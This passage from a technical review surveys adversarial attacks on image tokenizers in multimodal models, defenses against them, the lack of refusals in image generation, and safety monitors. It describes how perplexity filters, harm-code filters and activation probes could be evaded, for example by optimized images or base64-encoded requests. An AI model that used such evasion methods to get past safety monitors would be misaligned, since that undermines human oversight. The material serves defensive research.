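For classification, the tokenizer-only attack did almost as much damage as the whole-model attack. For questions about images, accuracy averaged 34.9% under the tokenizer-only attack and 6.4% under the whole-model attack. Allowing larger changes to the image, at 16/255, lowered accuracy under the tokenizer-only attack only to 29.8%. UniTok-MLLM can probably answer about that share of the questions without a usable image, because the wording often suggests the answer.

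The whole-model attack gets below this level because it pushes the model toward wrong answers. One of its three parts tries to make the model reply "maybe" to every question. The attack also combines three attempts, so some of the gap may come from having more chances to succeed. Still, attacking the tokenizer alone removed about half of the model's accuracy.

### Steering a caption

An attacker can also try to make the model describe something specific. With the tokenizer alone, the attacker chooses a second picture y and minimizes

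Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(y)‖²

This makes the tokenizer treat x like y, although x looks almost unchanged to a person. In the published examples, UniTok-MLLM captioned a still life of fruit as a resting Samoyed dog and a train as a panda in a zoo. The attacker never used the language model, and the changes stayed within 4/255.

This method controls the subject of the caption but not its wording. To make the model write a chosen sentence, such as the insult or the request for money described earlier, Bhagwatkar and colleagues had to follow gradients through the whole model. An attacker with only the tokenizer also can't search directly for a jailbreak image, because the tokenizer's weights contain no information about what the language model refuses. They would need a target picture already known to suppress refusal.

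The difference also shows when the de-tokenizer turns the attacked tokens back into a picture. After tokenizer-only steering, UniTok's reconstruction showed traces of the target picture, and the classifier mislabeled it too. After a whole-model attack toward a chosen category, the reconstruction still looked like the original, and the classifier labeled it correctly. A whole-model attack can therefore change the answer without much changing the content of the reconstructed picture. As with the captions, the evidence is a handful of examples, not a success rate.

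### Why changed tokens are a poor measure

An earlier paper, *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, added discrete tokens to an image classifier partly for their stability, describing them as "invariant under small perturbations". Bhagwatkar and colleagues later found that small deliberate changes to an image altered nearly all of the 128 tokens that TiTok uses to represent it. This happened even when the attack failed against FuseLIP, so the number of tokens changed is not a reliable measure of an attack's success.

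| Model and limit | Tokens changed, successful attacks | Tokens changed, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP-S, 2/255 | 124.5 | 76.8 |
| FuseLIP-S, 4/255 | 127.4 | 125.4 |
| FuseLIP-B, 2/255 | 122.8 | 118.3 |
| FuseLIP-B, 4/255 | 127.0 | 126.0 |

At 4/255, successful and failed attacks differ by only one or two tokens. The toy codebook helps explain why if we add a third code at (5, 0). Moving the vector from (0.48, 0.10) to (0.52, 0.10) changes token 1 to token 2, whose code is 1 unit away from the first. Moving it to (3.10, 0.10) instead changes token 1 to token 3, whose code is 5 units away. Both attacks change one token, but the second is more likely to change the meaning.

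In a real codebook with thousands of entries, many neighboring codes probably represent similar image patches. Swapping one for another may do little harm if the large model has learned similar embeddings for them. This is why the attack is designed to move vectors as far as possible rather than change as many integers as possible.

Harmless processing also changes most tokens. In *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025) wanted to hide a statistical watermark in the tokens a model chose, so they needed those tokens to be stable. They generated 1,000 images with Taming, an older model, turned the tokens into pixels, and tokenized the pixels again.

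| What happened to the image before it was tokenized again | Tokens changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 69% |
| Blur | 74% |
| Random noise | 83% |
| Doubled brightness | 89% |
| Mirror image | 99% |

The mirror image is an extreme case because mirroring moves the content, and the count compares tokens position by position. Text is far more stable, with only 0.5% of tokens changing when Jovanović and colleagues repeated the test on text from Llama 3.1.

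Taming and TiTok are different tokenizers, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, a high count is weak evidence of an attack, since ordinary compression can also raise the count. It is also weak evidence that an attack worked, so researchers need to measure the effect on the model's output.

### Fine-tuning the tokenizer

The attack can also serve as training data for a defense. Bhagwatkar and colleagues fine-tuned the tokenizer's encoder on images that they attacked afresh at each training step. With θ for the encoder's weights, the objective is to find

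min over θ of the average, across images x, of max over δ of Σᵢ ‖hᵢ^θ(x + δ) − hᵢ^original(x)‖²

The inner maximum finds a damaging change to the picture. The outer minimum adjusts the encoder so that it gives the altered picture roughly the same vectors as the original tokenizer gave the clean one. The match doesn't have to be exact. In the two-code toy example, any vector whose first value stays below 0.50 still becomes token 1.

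The training changes only the encoder and leaves the codebook, de-tokenizer and language model frozen, so the new encoder can replace the old one without further training. One pass through ImageNet was enough, and no labels are needed. The next table gives UniTok-MLLM's average accuracy on the three sets of questions under whole-model attacks, depending on how large a change the encoder faced in training.

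| Limit in training | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tokenizer | 66.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| 4/255 | 62.5% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| 8/255 | 59.1% | 47.1% | 39.4% |
| 12/255 | 57.5% | 47.0% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | 54.6% | 45.6% | 38.6% |

The best result at 4/255 is 40.0%, up from 6.4%, but accuracy on clean images falls by more than nine points. Training at 8/255 seems better, since it gives nearly the same protection with a smaller loss of accuracy. Training at 16/255 is worse on every measure. The lost accuracy may mean missing detail in practice. In one published example, the original model described a photograph as a police officer on a motorcycle, while the version with the robust tokenizer described it as a motorcyclist. An encoder that loses details like this might also lose details that show a picture is dangerous, though Bhagwatkar and colleagues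 didn't test that.

Training only the tokenizer also carried over to other tasks better than training a whole classifier did. Training TiTok together with a classifier for ten kinds of object produced a pair that resisted attacks on that task very well, but FuseLIP performed poorly with the resulting tokenizer, even without an attack. Its accuracy on two tasks that involve finding the right image dropped from about 70% to 32% and 15%. With the tokenizer-only method, accuracy stayed around 60%, and each training step took less than half as long.

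One of their results overstates the defense. After fine-tuning, the tokenizer-only attack changed an average of zero tokens in nearly every test. But a whole-model attack at 4/255 still reduced FuseLIP-B's accuracy on Imagenette from 89.6% to 48.8% with the tokenizer trained at 8/255. FuseLIP receives nothing from the picture except its tokens, so this attack must have changed some of them. The tokenizer-only attack had therefore become too weak to find the harmful changes. The whole-model results are a better guide to the defense's strength, though a stronger attack could reduce accuracy further.

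(In research on image generation, a "robust" tokenizer can mean something else. *Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training* (2025) uses the word for a tokenizer that tolerates a model's own mistakes when it generates image tokens, which doesn't imply resistance to attackers.)

### The cost of keeping the old codebook

Keeping the new vectors close to the old ones makes the tokenizer easy to replace, but may also limit its robustness. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found such a limit in LLaVA, an adapter-based model. They compared LLaVA trained on top of FARE, a version of CLIP that stays close to the original vectors, with LLaVA trained on top of an encoder that was given adversarial images throughout its large-scale training.

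Under the strongest attack tested, at 8/255, LLaVA answered 14.2% of questions correctly with FARE and 25.9% with the other encoder. On clean images, it answered 48.5% correctly with FARE and 51.9% with the other encoder. The same idea may work for image tokens, but the developer would have to make the tokenizer robust before training the large model, because replacing the codebook afterwards would change the meaning of every image token the model had learned.

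The choice of attack also made a large difference in their results. With FARE, accuracy at the same limit was 25.9% under a weaker attack, almost twice the accuracy under the strongest one.

Widespread use of one robust tokenizer would create another problem. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) kept LLaVA's language model fixed and changed only the vision encoder. Adversarial images made with ordinary CLIP had almost no effect on versions of the model with robust encoders, but images made with one robust encoder worked more often against the others. These encoders also produce continuous vectors rather than discrete tokens, but if robust tokenizers behave similarly, an attacker who breaks one could gain an advantage against several models, even if their developers trained the tokenizers separately.

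### Q-MLLM's two levels

Zhao and colleagues presented Q-MLLM at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. It quantizes the output of CLIP in an adapter-based model, rather than making an existing tokenizer robust. CLIP produces 576 vectors for parts of the image and one that summarizes the whole image. Q-MLLM quantizes both kinds, for different purposes.

Q-MLLM maps the summary vector to one of 128 codes and uses that code only to filter out harmful images. To build the filter, Zhao and colleagues tokenized about 50 images from each harmful category, such as guns or pornography, along with 500 neutral images. For each code k, they calculated P(c | k), the share of its images that came from category c. If one harmful category accounted for more than 60%, they marked the code as harmful. Suppose 40 images received code 17 and 30 of them showed guns. Guns would account for 75%, so Q-MLLM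 would reject any later image with code 17 before the language model processed it. This is a system-level refusal, even though the filter is part of the design.

The second level, the proposed defense against adversarial images, consists of the 576 patch codes that the language model receives.

The two levels performed quite differently. When Zhao and colleagues asked models to describe harmful pictures, the 7-billion-parameter Q-MLLM responded safely in 75.9% of cases, compared with 1.0% for LLaVA-1.5. Q-MLLM's safe-response rate was 92.3% for pornography but 62.9% for insulting gestures. It also wrongly flagged 3.6% of neutral images. Quantization may not explain this result, because SafeCLIP, which also uses CLIP's summary vector to detect harmful images, reached 66.8%. Zhao and colleagues attribute Q-MLLM's advantage over SafeCLIP to extra training that brought the summary vector closer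 to the meaning of the image's caption.

As described earlier, Q-MLLM gave near-perfect protection against gradient-based jailbreaks. Applying the same approach to another model, InstructBLIP, raised the share of safe responses to the attack with unlimited changes from 33.2% to 100%, so the result is less likely to depend on one particular language model. But Zhao and colleagues don't separate the contributions of the two levels. The filter may have stopped some adversarial images because they received a harmful summary code, without any help from the patch codes.

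### Was Q-MLLM tested against surrogate gradients?

Zhao and colleagues report no attack that deliberately used a surrogate gradient. Of the four attacks they tested, two are standard gradient attacks, while FigStep and MM-SafetyBench put harmful content into an image without using gradients. In discussing limitations, they name random search as an untested threat but don't mention surrogate gradients. They also didn't try an attack on the vectors before quantization.

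Omitting that kind of attack is serious because Q-MLLM uses a standard, frozen CLIP encoder. Malik and colleagues reduced LLaVA's accuracy to 0% when it used the same type of encoder. A quantizer doesn't make the encoder more stable, so it helps only if the changed vectors still round to harmless codes. The harm filter is also vulnerable, since an attacker with the weights could use ordinary gradients to move a harmful picture's summary vector toward a neutral code.

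Zhao and colleagues also argue that the protection arises because small steps can't carry a vector across the boundary to another code, so the attack gets stuck. They show that the attacker's loss hardly changed with steps of 0.5/255 and that larger steps made more progress. But small steps add up. In the toy example, eight steps of 0.005 move the vector from 0.48 to 0.52 and change the token. Over the 2,000 steps of the attack, steps of 0.5/255 could move a color value across its full range almost four times. If the attack still got stuck, its gradient was probably missing or kept pointing in unhelpful directions, which a good surrogate gradient could fix.

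### Reconciling the two results

UniTok-MLLM and Q-MLLM both put a quantizer between the image and the language model, yet UniTok-MLLM lost nearly all its accuracy under attack, while Q-MLLM almost never gave a harmful answer. This may be because Q-MLLM's quantization is coarser. It chooses one of 16,000 codes for each part of the image, while UniTok combines eight codes, which allows far more possibilities. Some support comes from audio research, where *Trade-offs Between Capacity and Robustness in Neural Audio Codecs* found that coarse quantization suppressed adversarial noise but damaged the speech, while finer quantization preserved both.

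But this explanation is probably not enough. TiTok is much coarser than Q-MLLM's tokenizer, yet a whole-model attack at 4/255 cut the average accuracy of FuseLIP-B, which uses TiTok, from 77.3% to 0.6%. TiTok encodes an image as 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries, so each token carries 13 bits and the image takes 1,664 bits. Q-MLLM uses 576 codes of about 14 bits each, or roughly 8,000 bits.

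The difference between the attacks is a more likely explanation. Bhagwatkar and colleagues designed theirs to work around the quantizer, and Zhao and colleagues report no attempt to do so. The attacks also had different goals, and a wrong answer is easier to cause than a jailbreak. Q-MLLM could therefore give wrong answers under attack and still refuse every dangerous request. Running the straight-through attack on Q-MLLM and measuring both accuracy and refusal would show how much each explanation contributes.

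A robust tokenizer doesn't necessarily protect against jailbreaks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained theirs against changes too small for people to notice easily, but someone trying to jailbreak a model can usually upload any picture, as in the attack on Chameleon. Protection also drops sharply when the changes are larger than those used in training. UniTok with an encoder trained at a limit of 4/255 correctly classified 62.5% of ImageNet pictures under a tokenizer-only attack with the same limit, but only 0.8% when the limit rose to 16/255.

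Some evidence links the two kinds of robustness. Malik and colleagues attacked LLaVA with altered images and harmful text, and found that their robust models, which they hadn't trained against jailbreaks, produced much less toxic output at every attack strength tested. But LLaVA receives images as continuous vectors rather than discrete tokens, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues didn't test whether their robust tokenizers make a safety-trained model harder to jailbreak.

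## Refusal when the output is an image

A model asked for a harmful picture can decline in words, draw something harmless instead, or draw what the user wanted. It can decline in words only if the software around it allows a text reply, and for most open models the software doesn't. When Peng and colleagues asked eight open unified models to draw harmful images, they recorded no refusals, although several of these models often refuse harmful text requests. Proprietary systems refuse some image requests, but mostly through filters around the model.

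### Fixing the output type in advance

In a shared-token model, words and image tokens can compete for the same position. When a user asks for a picture, the model gives a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, including "Sorry" and the marker that starts an image. The software that runs the model can narrow this choice. If A is the set of tokens it allows at that position, the model picks from

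p′(x) = p(x) / Σ p(y) over all y in A, when x is in A, and p′(x) = 0 otherwise

Suppose a model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.90 and the start-of-image marker a probability of 0.02. If the software allows only the marker, the marker's probability becomes 1. The model then draws the picture, and the user never learns that it would very likely have refused.

In the setup that Lee and colleagues tested, Janus-Pro answers every request for a picture with exactly 576 discrete image tokens, one for each cell of a 24 × 24 grid, which leaves no position for a word. Emu3's separate drawing version continues a caption with image tokens. Bagel and Show-o2 draw by diffusion rather than by choosing image tokens, and once the software starts that process, it ends with a picture of some kind.

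Peng and colleagues attribute the missing refusals to pipelines that can return only images. Their scoring also contributes, because the judge can label only text replies as refusals. A model that always returns an image gets a refusal rate of zero, whatever the image shows. These zeros reflect how developers set up the pipelines and don't measure what the models would do if they could answer in words.

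Chameleon would be the natural model for testing that because, according to Lee and colleagues, its fine-tuning data included a safety category. Its image generation was unavailable for Uni-SafeBench, but Tar-7B could be used instead, since it occasionally produces image tokens even in text tasks. Researchers could send it harmful drawing requests without restricting the output type and count how often it refuses in text.

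### Safety scores without refusals

Uni-SafeBench contains 390 requests for harmful images. The table gives the results Peng and colleagues report, along with a drawing score that measures how well a model follows complex but harmless prompts.

| Model | How it draws | Explicit refusals | Both-Safe rate | Drawing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JanusFlow | Continuous vectors | 0% | 0.762 | 0.318 |
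| Harmon | Continuous vectors | 0% | 0.723 | 0.346 |
| Emu3 | Discrete tokens | 0% | 0.708 | 0.346 |
| Tar-1.5B | Discrete tokens, then a de-tokenizer | 0% | 0.687 | 0.364 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Not disclosed | 22.3% | 0.669 | 0.370 |
| Janus-Pro | Discrete tokens | 0% | 0.662 | 0.358 |
| Show-o2 | Diffusion | 0% | 0.659 | 0.392 |
| Bagel | Diffusion | 0% | 0.636 | 0.375 |
| Tar-7B | Discrete tokens, then a de-tokenizer | 0% | 0.582 | 0.388 |

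Among the eight open models, those that follow drawing prompts better tend to be less safe. The correlation between the drawing score and the Both-Safe rate is about −0.88. Some of the models are closely related, so this is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be. The pattern still makes sense, because a model that can't refuse and hasn't been trained to draw something safer avoids unsafe images mainly by failing to draw what the user asked for.

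Bagel's results by category fit this. Its Both-Safe rate was 90% for requests involving identity documents or the private lives of public figures, but 20% for self-harm, with 30 requests in each category. Peng and colleagues suggest that Bagel may simply be bad at drawing particular people. Drawing with discrete tokens makes no obvious difference, since the scores of models that do so overlap with those of the other models.

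Gemini's Both-Safe rate was about the same as Janus-Pro's, even though Gemini refused more than a fifth of the requests and Janus-Pro can't refuse. If the judge rated every refusal as safe, Gemini's rate on the requests it didn't refuse was (0.669 − 0.223) / (1 − 0.223), or about 0.57, slightly below Tar-7B's.

The unsafe rates in the table are less certain than they look, because they depend on the judge. The original judge agreed with human annotators on about 92% of the images, but a much larger judge classified 45.5% of Tar-7B's images as unsafe in light of the request, compared with 20.4% for the original. The rates for Gemini, Bagel and Janus-Pro also roughly doubled under the larger judge. The human labels support the lower rates.

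### UniSAFE's shared targets

Requests for text and requests for images are hard to compare because they usually differ in content as well as output. Lee and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in UniSAFE, published in March 2026. They took short descriptions of something harmful, such as a knife attack, and placed each in an ordinary setting to create a "target", the output that a safe model should not produce. They then wrote several requests that could lead to the same target.

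A user could request a picture of someone threatening a passenger with a knife by describing the scene directly. The user could also supply a picture of a person holding an umbrella and ask the model to replace the umbrella with a knife, or split the scene between two harmless pictures and ask the model to combine them. Finally, the user could have the model draw a harmless picture and then change it in three further steps.

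Each of the 781 image targets has these four versions, and each of the 1,226 text targets has three, which gives 6,802 cases. UniSAFE can compare drawing with editing on the same harm because both versions share a target. The image and text targets are separate sets, so comparing images with text also changes the harm.

The table shows attack success rates for five of the systems. Requests are in text unless the row is labeled otherwise, and a dash marks a task that a model doesn't support.

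| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | Bagel | Janus-Pro | OmniGen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write text | 6.2% | 36.4% | 54.5% | 50.3% | 44.3% |
| Write text, request inside an image | 5.5% | 26.5% | 46.1% | 22.6% | 32.8% |
| Write text, request split between image and text | 12.7% | 36.0% | 42.0% | 36.3% | 34.6% |
| Draw an image | 26.4% | 44.0% | 66.8% | 64.1% | 55.8% |
| Edit an image | 29.0% | 51.6% | 55.0% | – | 44.9% |
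| Combine two images | 34.8% | 43.5% | – | – | 26.1% |
| Edit over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% | 60.2% | – | 17.4% |

The paper's text puts GPT-5's rate on text output below 5%, but the results table has the higher figures given here. GPT-5 has the largest gap, producing harmful output four times as often when drawing as when writing. Bagel and Janus-Pro have smaller gaps of 12 to 14 points.

Gemini's gap is between two different models, because Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures. They reached GPT-5 through a single interface, but such an interface can pass image requests to a different model. UniSAFE also includes none of the four main shared-token models (Chameleon, Emu3, Tar and LongCat-Next), so it is evidence about image output in general. The closest models it includes are Janus-Pro and the original Show-o, which both generate images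 with discrete tokens.

The open models seem safer on some of the harder tasks. OmniGen2, which generates images by diffusion, falls from 55.8% for generating images to 17.4% for editing them over several turns. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because such models often misunderstand the instructions.

### Model-level and system-level refusals

Lee and colleagues counted errors and empty replies as system-level refusals, and replies that began with a phrase such as "I cannot" as model-level refusals. They also checked the phrases by hand. For harmful text requests, GPT-5's refusals were mostly model-level, while Gemini's were mostly system-level. For image requests, every refusal from either company's product was system-level.

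The models might still have declined if given the chance. A filter that blocks a request before the model responds hides what the model would have done, and an interface that returns only a picture or an error cannot show a written reply.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as built into GPT-4o, and in ChatGPT the model could decline image requests. In OpenAI's tests for that launch, filters alone prevented a policy violation in 95.5% of cases based on outside testers' attacks. Adding refusals by the chat model raised this to 97.1%, but it also raised the share of acceptable requests that the system refused from 5.9% to 14.4%.

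UniSAFE's published averages also make it possible to estimate how often GPT-5 refused. On its scale, a refusal counts as 0, harmless output as 1 and harmful output as 2 or 3. Let r be the share of refusals, a the attack success rate and h the share of outputs rated 3. The average rating is then

R = (1 − r − a) + 2(a − h) + 3h = 1 − r + a + h

so r = 1 + a + h − R. The value of h isn't in the results table, but it can't be negative or larger than a, and r can't exceed 1 − a. These limits give a range for r.

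| GPT-5 task | a | R | Refused | Harmful share of the outputs it did produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write text | 0.062 | 0.47 | 59–65% | 15–18% |
| Draw an image | 0.264 | 0.78 | 48–74% | At least 51% |
| Combine two images | 0.348 | 1.27 | 8–43% | 38–61% |

GPT-5 may have refused to draw about as often as it refused to write. When it didn't refuse, most of its text replies were harmless, but at least half of its pictures were harmful. A text reply can explain the safe part of a topic and leave out the rest, while a picture of the requested scene usually contains the harmful element. GPT-5 refused requests to combine images less often than requests to draw from text.

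### Why image output scores worse

Judge error can't account for the gap between GPT-5's success rates for writing and drawing. Across the three judge models, its success rate ranged from 2.1% to 12.3% for writing and from 23.4% to 28.5% for drawing, so even the lowest drawing rate is 11 points above the highest writing rate.

The evidence for Gemini's gap is much weaker. Lee and colleagues had people rate a sample of the outputs on the same risk scale, and these raters found Gemini's text replies riskier than its drawings, with averages of 1.69 and 1.42. The judge models had mostly underrated the harm in Gemini's text. For GPT-5, the human raters still found drawings riskier than text, at 0.92 against 0.63. Human and automated ratings had a reported correlation of 0.962 across models and tasks, but judges can be too lenient on one kind of output and still correlate highly with human ratings.

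Differences in the kinds of harm probably explain some of the remaining gap. Only the image set includes copyright and the commercial use of a person's likeness, while only the text set includes cyberattacks, privacy violations and scams. The shared categories also have different definitions. In the image set, violence includes threats without gore, such as a person brandishing a weapon, and this was one of the areas where the tested models did worst. Such scenes are common in films, and a company may have decided to allow them. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, by OpenAI's head of model behavior, describes a shift at the launch of GPT-4o's image generation from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" toward preventing real-world harm. Some of UniSAFE's successful attacks may therefore have produced pictures that OpenAI's policy permits.

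Another possible explanation is that filters miss harm that emerges only when harmless parts are combined. UniSAFE tests this well because its drawing and editing versions share a target. GPT-5's rate rises from 26.4% for drawing to 34.8% for combining images, which is consistent with this explanation. But its rate for drawing, which involves no combination, is already 20 points higher than for text, so combination can explain only a small part of GPT-5's gap. Gemini's rate is almost the same for drawing and combining.

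A lack of safety training for image output may also explain why models fail to refuse, especially open models such as Emu3 and LongCat-Next, whose reports describe no such training. The benchmarks can't isolate this effect, because a pipeline fixed to image output would stop even a model trained to refuse in words from doing so. Such a model would have to learn to draw a harmless picture instead. OpenAI has since trained a system to do this, with results described below.

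### Image editing

In Uni-SafeBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image performed worst at editing. Peng and colleagues gave it 229 requests to turn an ordinary picture into a harmful one and recorded a Both-Safe rate of 0.524. Gemini explicitly refused 35.8% of the requests, and the judge considered 45.4% of its responses unsafe in light of the request, so about 71% of the edits it carried out were judged harmful. The equivalent figure for generating images from text was 25%. The editing and text-to-image requests weren't matched, so part of the difference may come from their content.

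Only two open models in the benchmark can edit:

| Model | Explicit refusals | Unsafe given the request | Unsafe by itself | Both-Safe rate | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 35.8% | 45.4% | 20.5% | 0.524 | 84.5 |
| Bagel | 0% | 50.2% | 27.1% | 0.450 | 69.4 |
| Tar-7B | 0% | 12.2% | 6.6% | 0.852 | 33.5 |

Tar-7B looks safest, and editing is its best task for safety. But it also has by far the lowest score for ordinary edits, so it probably failed to make many of the harmful changes. Bagel did slightly worse on some questions about images than on editing. Editing is a serious weakness in the two models that edit well, though not the weakest point of every model.

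Many harmful edits are hard to recognize without the instruction, because a small change can look innocent to someone who doesn't know its purpose. The judge rated 20.5% of Gemini's results unsafe when it saw them alone, less than half the rate when it also had the instruction. People also found these cases difficult, and the judge's agreement with human labels dropped to 80% when it saw only the result.

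The wording of the instruction also strongly influences what commercial editors allow. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (November 2026) reported tests of editing systems from the Gemini, GPT and Qwen families with safe and unsafe pictures. When the instruction was openly harmful, the picture made almost no difference. Gemini allowed 13.1% of edits to safe pictures and 12.7% of edits to unsafe ones, while GPT allowed 18.5% and 18.3%.

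Neutral instructions led to far more permissive behavior, with all three systems allowing more than 82% of the edits. Gemini and GPT allowed edits to unsafe pictures 14 to 16 points less often than edits to safe ones. Yet both were stricter about safe pictures with harmful instructions, even though that combination had a lower average score for harmful content (0.113) than unsafe pictures with neutral instructions (0.195). Qwen's system didn't become much stricter even when the instruction was openly harmful.

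This fits UniSAFE's results, since its editing instructions were deliberately written without harmful words. Similarly, when models answer questions about images, harmful wording triggers refusal more reliably than harmful pictures do.

### Generated images that return as input

When a user edits an image over several turns, the model receives its own earlier picture as input. Checking each instruction separately may miss a gradual change from a harmless scene to a harmful one. UniSAFE reports success rates of 31.3% for GPT-5 and 53.9% for Gemini over several turns, compared with 29.0% and 51.6% for a single edit. These differences are small, so the extra turns seem to matter less than the output being an image.

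An image that a model generates can also influence what it later writes. In *Unsafe by Reciprocity*, Wang and Huang (2026) found that unsafe content can pass between image generation and text answers in Bagel and Janus-Pro and lead to more harmful output. Both models read images as continuous vectors, so the result doesn't show what would happen in a shared-token model whose own image tokens stay in its sequence.

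### Newer image systems

Since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, OpenAI has published results for two newer generations of its image models, but it hasn't disclosed whether they use discrete image tokens. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports that the standard mode produced a policy-violating picture in 22.0% of attempts with prompts designed to cause one. In thinking mode, where the model reasons about the request before drawing, the rate was 6.7%. Both rates count pictures before the filters removed any.

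OpenAI credits the lower rate to training that teaches the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe picture. This is good evidence that a model can learn to respond safely in images without refusing in text. But thinking mode also adds reasoning and tools such as web search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

After filtering, violating pictures got through at almost the same rate in both modes, about 0.9% and 0.8% of attempts. Thinking mode produced fewer violating pictures before filtering, but the filters caught a smaller share of them.

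OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* compares two newer models, called Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 on another set of adversarial prompts.

| System | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

The differences in the last column are small enough to be chance, as OpenAI acknowledges. The averages also combine two very different ways of staying safe. Sunburst drew a safe picture 90.4% of the time for prompts about politics but only 10.4% of the time for sexual content, where the system blocked another 89.1%.

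The rate of about 1% isn't comparable to the 26.4% that Lee and colleagues measured for GPT-5. OpenAI chose its own prompts and judged the pictures by its own policy, while UniSAFE uses disguised requests and a broader definition of harm. Running UniSAFE on the newer systems would show how much has changed.

More capable image models can draw legible, detailed text, which also creates a risk that older ones mostly avoided. A system could refuse to write dangerous instructions but still put them in a diagram. OpenAI had a bioweapons expert review infographics that Images 2.0 drew in response to harmful prompts. The expert found a few of them accurate enough to help a novice. OpenAI now applies a biological-risk policy to every picture the system receives or produces.

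## What monitors can detect in mixed image and text sequences

A monitor is a check that runs alongside a model and flags requests or outputs, whether or not the model refuses. It can read token probabilities, the model's internal activations, the finished image, or the whole exchange between user and model. A shared token stream gives a monitor more to read, because the model predicts image tokens as well as words and keeps both in one sequence. It's less clear that the extra data reveals harm, and few researchers have tested this on shared-token models.

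### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a sequence is to a language model. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, based on everything before it, the perplexity of N tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

Suppose a request has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its perplexity is 2.8, slightly less than the 3 it would be if each token were chosen from three equally likely options. Adding two nonsense tokens, each with probability 0.01, raises the perplexity to 9.3. A filter that rejects anything above 5 would allow the original request and block the longer one. GCG often produces nonsense of this kind, so perplexity filtering became a common defense against it.

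Chameleon predicts image tokens as well as text tokens, so one pass through the model gives a perplexity for both. An adapter-based model can't compute perplexity for an image, because it never predicts the vectors it receives from one. Rando and colleagues used Chameleon's perplexity to check whether a perplexity filter would catch the adversarial images they had made with tokenizer shortcuts. They compared those images with 50 ordinary ones, and the GCG texts with the same requests without an attack.

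| Attack on Chameleon-7B | Change in average perplexity per token |
|---|---|
| Image per request, one-hot shortcut | −1.14 |
| Image per request, embedding shortcut | −1.21 |
| One image for many requests, either shortcut | −1.08 to −1.29 |
| GCG text per request | +2.51 |
| One GCG text made from 10 requests | +0.14 |
| One GCG text made from 20 requests | +3.02 |

A filter that flags a rise of 2 points would catch most of the GCG texts in this table but none of the images. The images differ from ordinary ones in the opposite direction because they are more predictable to the model. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch them would also block typical harmless images.

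A developer could try flagging images with unusually low perplexity instead. Rando and colleagues report only averages, so we can't tell whether that would work. If ordinary pictures differ from each other by several points, a shift of 1.1 would be too small to stand out. Plain pictures, such as a clear sky, probably have low perplexity too, so the filter could flag them by mistake. An attacker who knew about the filter could also add perplexity to the loss and optimize the image to have a normal value.

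Rando and colleagues computed these measurements with the shortcut still in the model, and they don't explain which image tokens they scored. The values could be different for an image that passes through the real tokenizer.

Mixing images and text also makes a perplexity filter worse at catching text attacks. Suppose an image's 1,024 tokens have an average −log p of 4, and a 50-token request has an average of 2. If an attacker adds 20 nonsense tokens with an average of 8, the perplexity of the text alone rises from 7 to 41, but that of the whole sequence rises only from 50 to 54. A filter for a shared-token model should therefore score the text and the image separately.

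Perplexity measures how unusual an input is, not how harmful it is. An ordinary photograph of a weapon with a plainly worded request would pass a perplexity filter. Some optimized attacks would also pass, since the GCG text optimized on 10 requests barely changed the perplexity and still succeeded on half of the requests it hadn't been optimized on.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It costs little to run, because the model computes those activations anyway. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, built one for Molmo-7B, an adapter-based model. They first looked for the layer at which pictures and their captions were most alike, using the score

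U = (average cosine similarity of an image and its own caption) − (average cosine similarity of an image and other captions)

The score was highest at layer 22 of 28. A small neural network was trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using that layer's activations, averaged over all the tokens of a request.

The probe detected 95.4% of harmful requests on average across six benchmarks that combine images and text. It also detected 99.6% of requests written inside an image in four disguised forms, such as rotated or mirrored text. When the writing was in base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, detection fell to 0.4%. Verma and colleagues point out that a probe may miss harm if the underlying model doesn't understand the input. A model that can't decode a request probably can't carry it out, but a stronger model might decode it later, while writing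 its reply.

These detection rates have a serious limitation. Every request in those image tests was harmful, so a probe that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The training set was also lopsided, with 3,024 harmful examples and 517 harmless ones. All of those examples included images, so the results don't show that a probe trained on text alone would work on images.

False alarms are a known problem even for text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested simple probes on text models from four families. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset didn't work on another. Images would probably make this worse, since D'Incà and colleagues found that pictures of all kinds shifted toward the refusal side in several adapter-based models.

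The same study has a more encouraging result for unified models built from a finished text model. Probes trained on a base model ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well in two of its successors, a reasoning model and a chat model, even though the direction associated with harm had rotated by up to 35 degrees. The old and new directions were still similar, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.82. Researchers could test whether a probe trained on Qwen2.5 still works on text in Tar-7B, and then whether it responds to Tar's image tokens.

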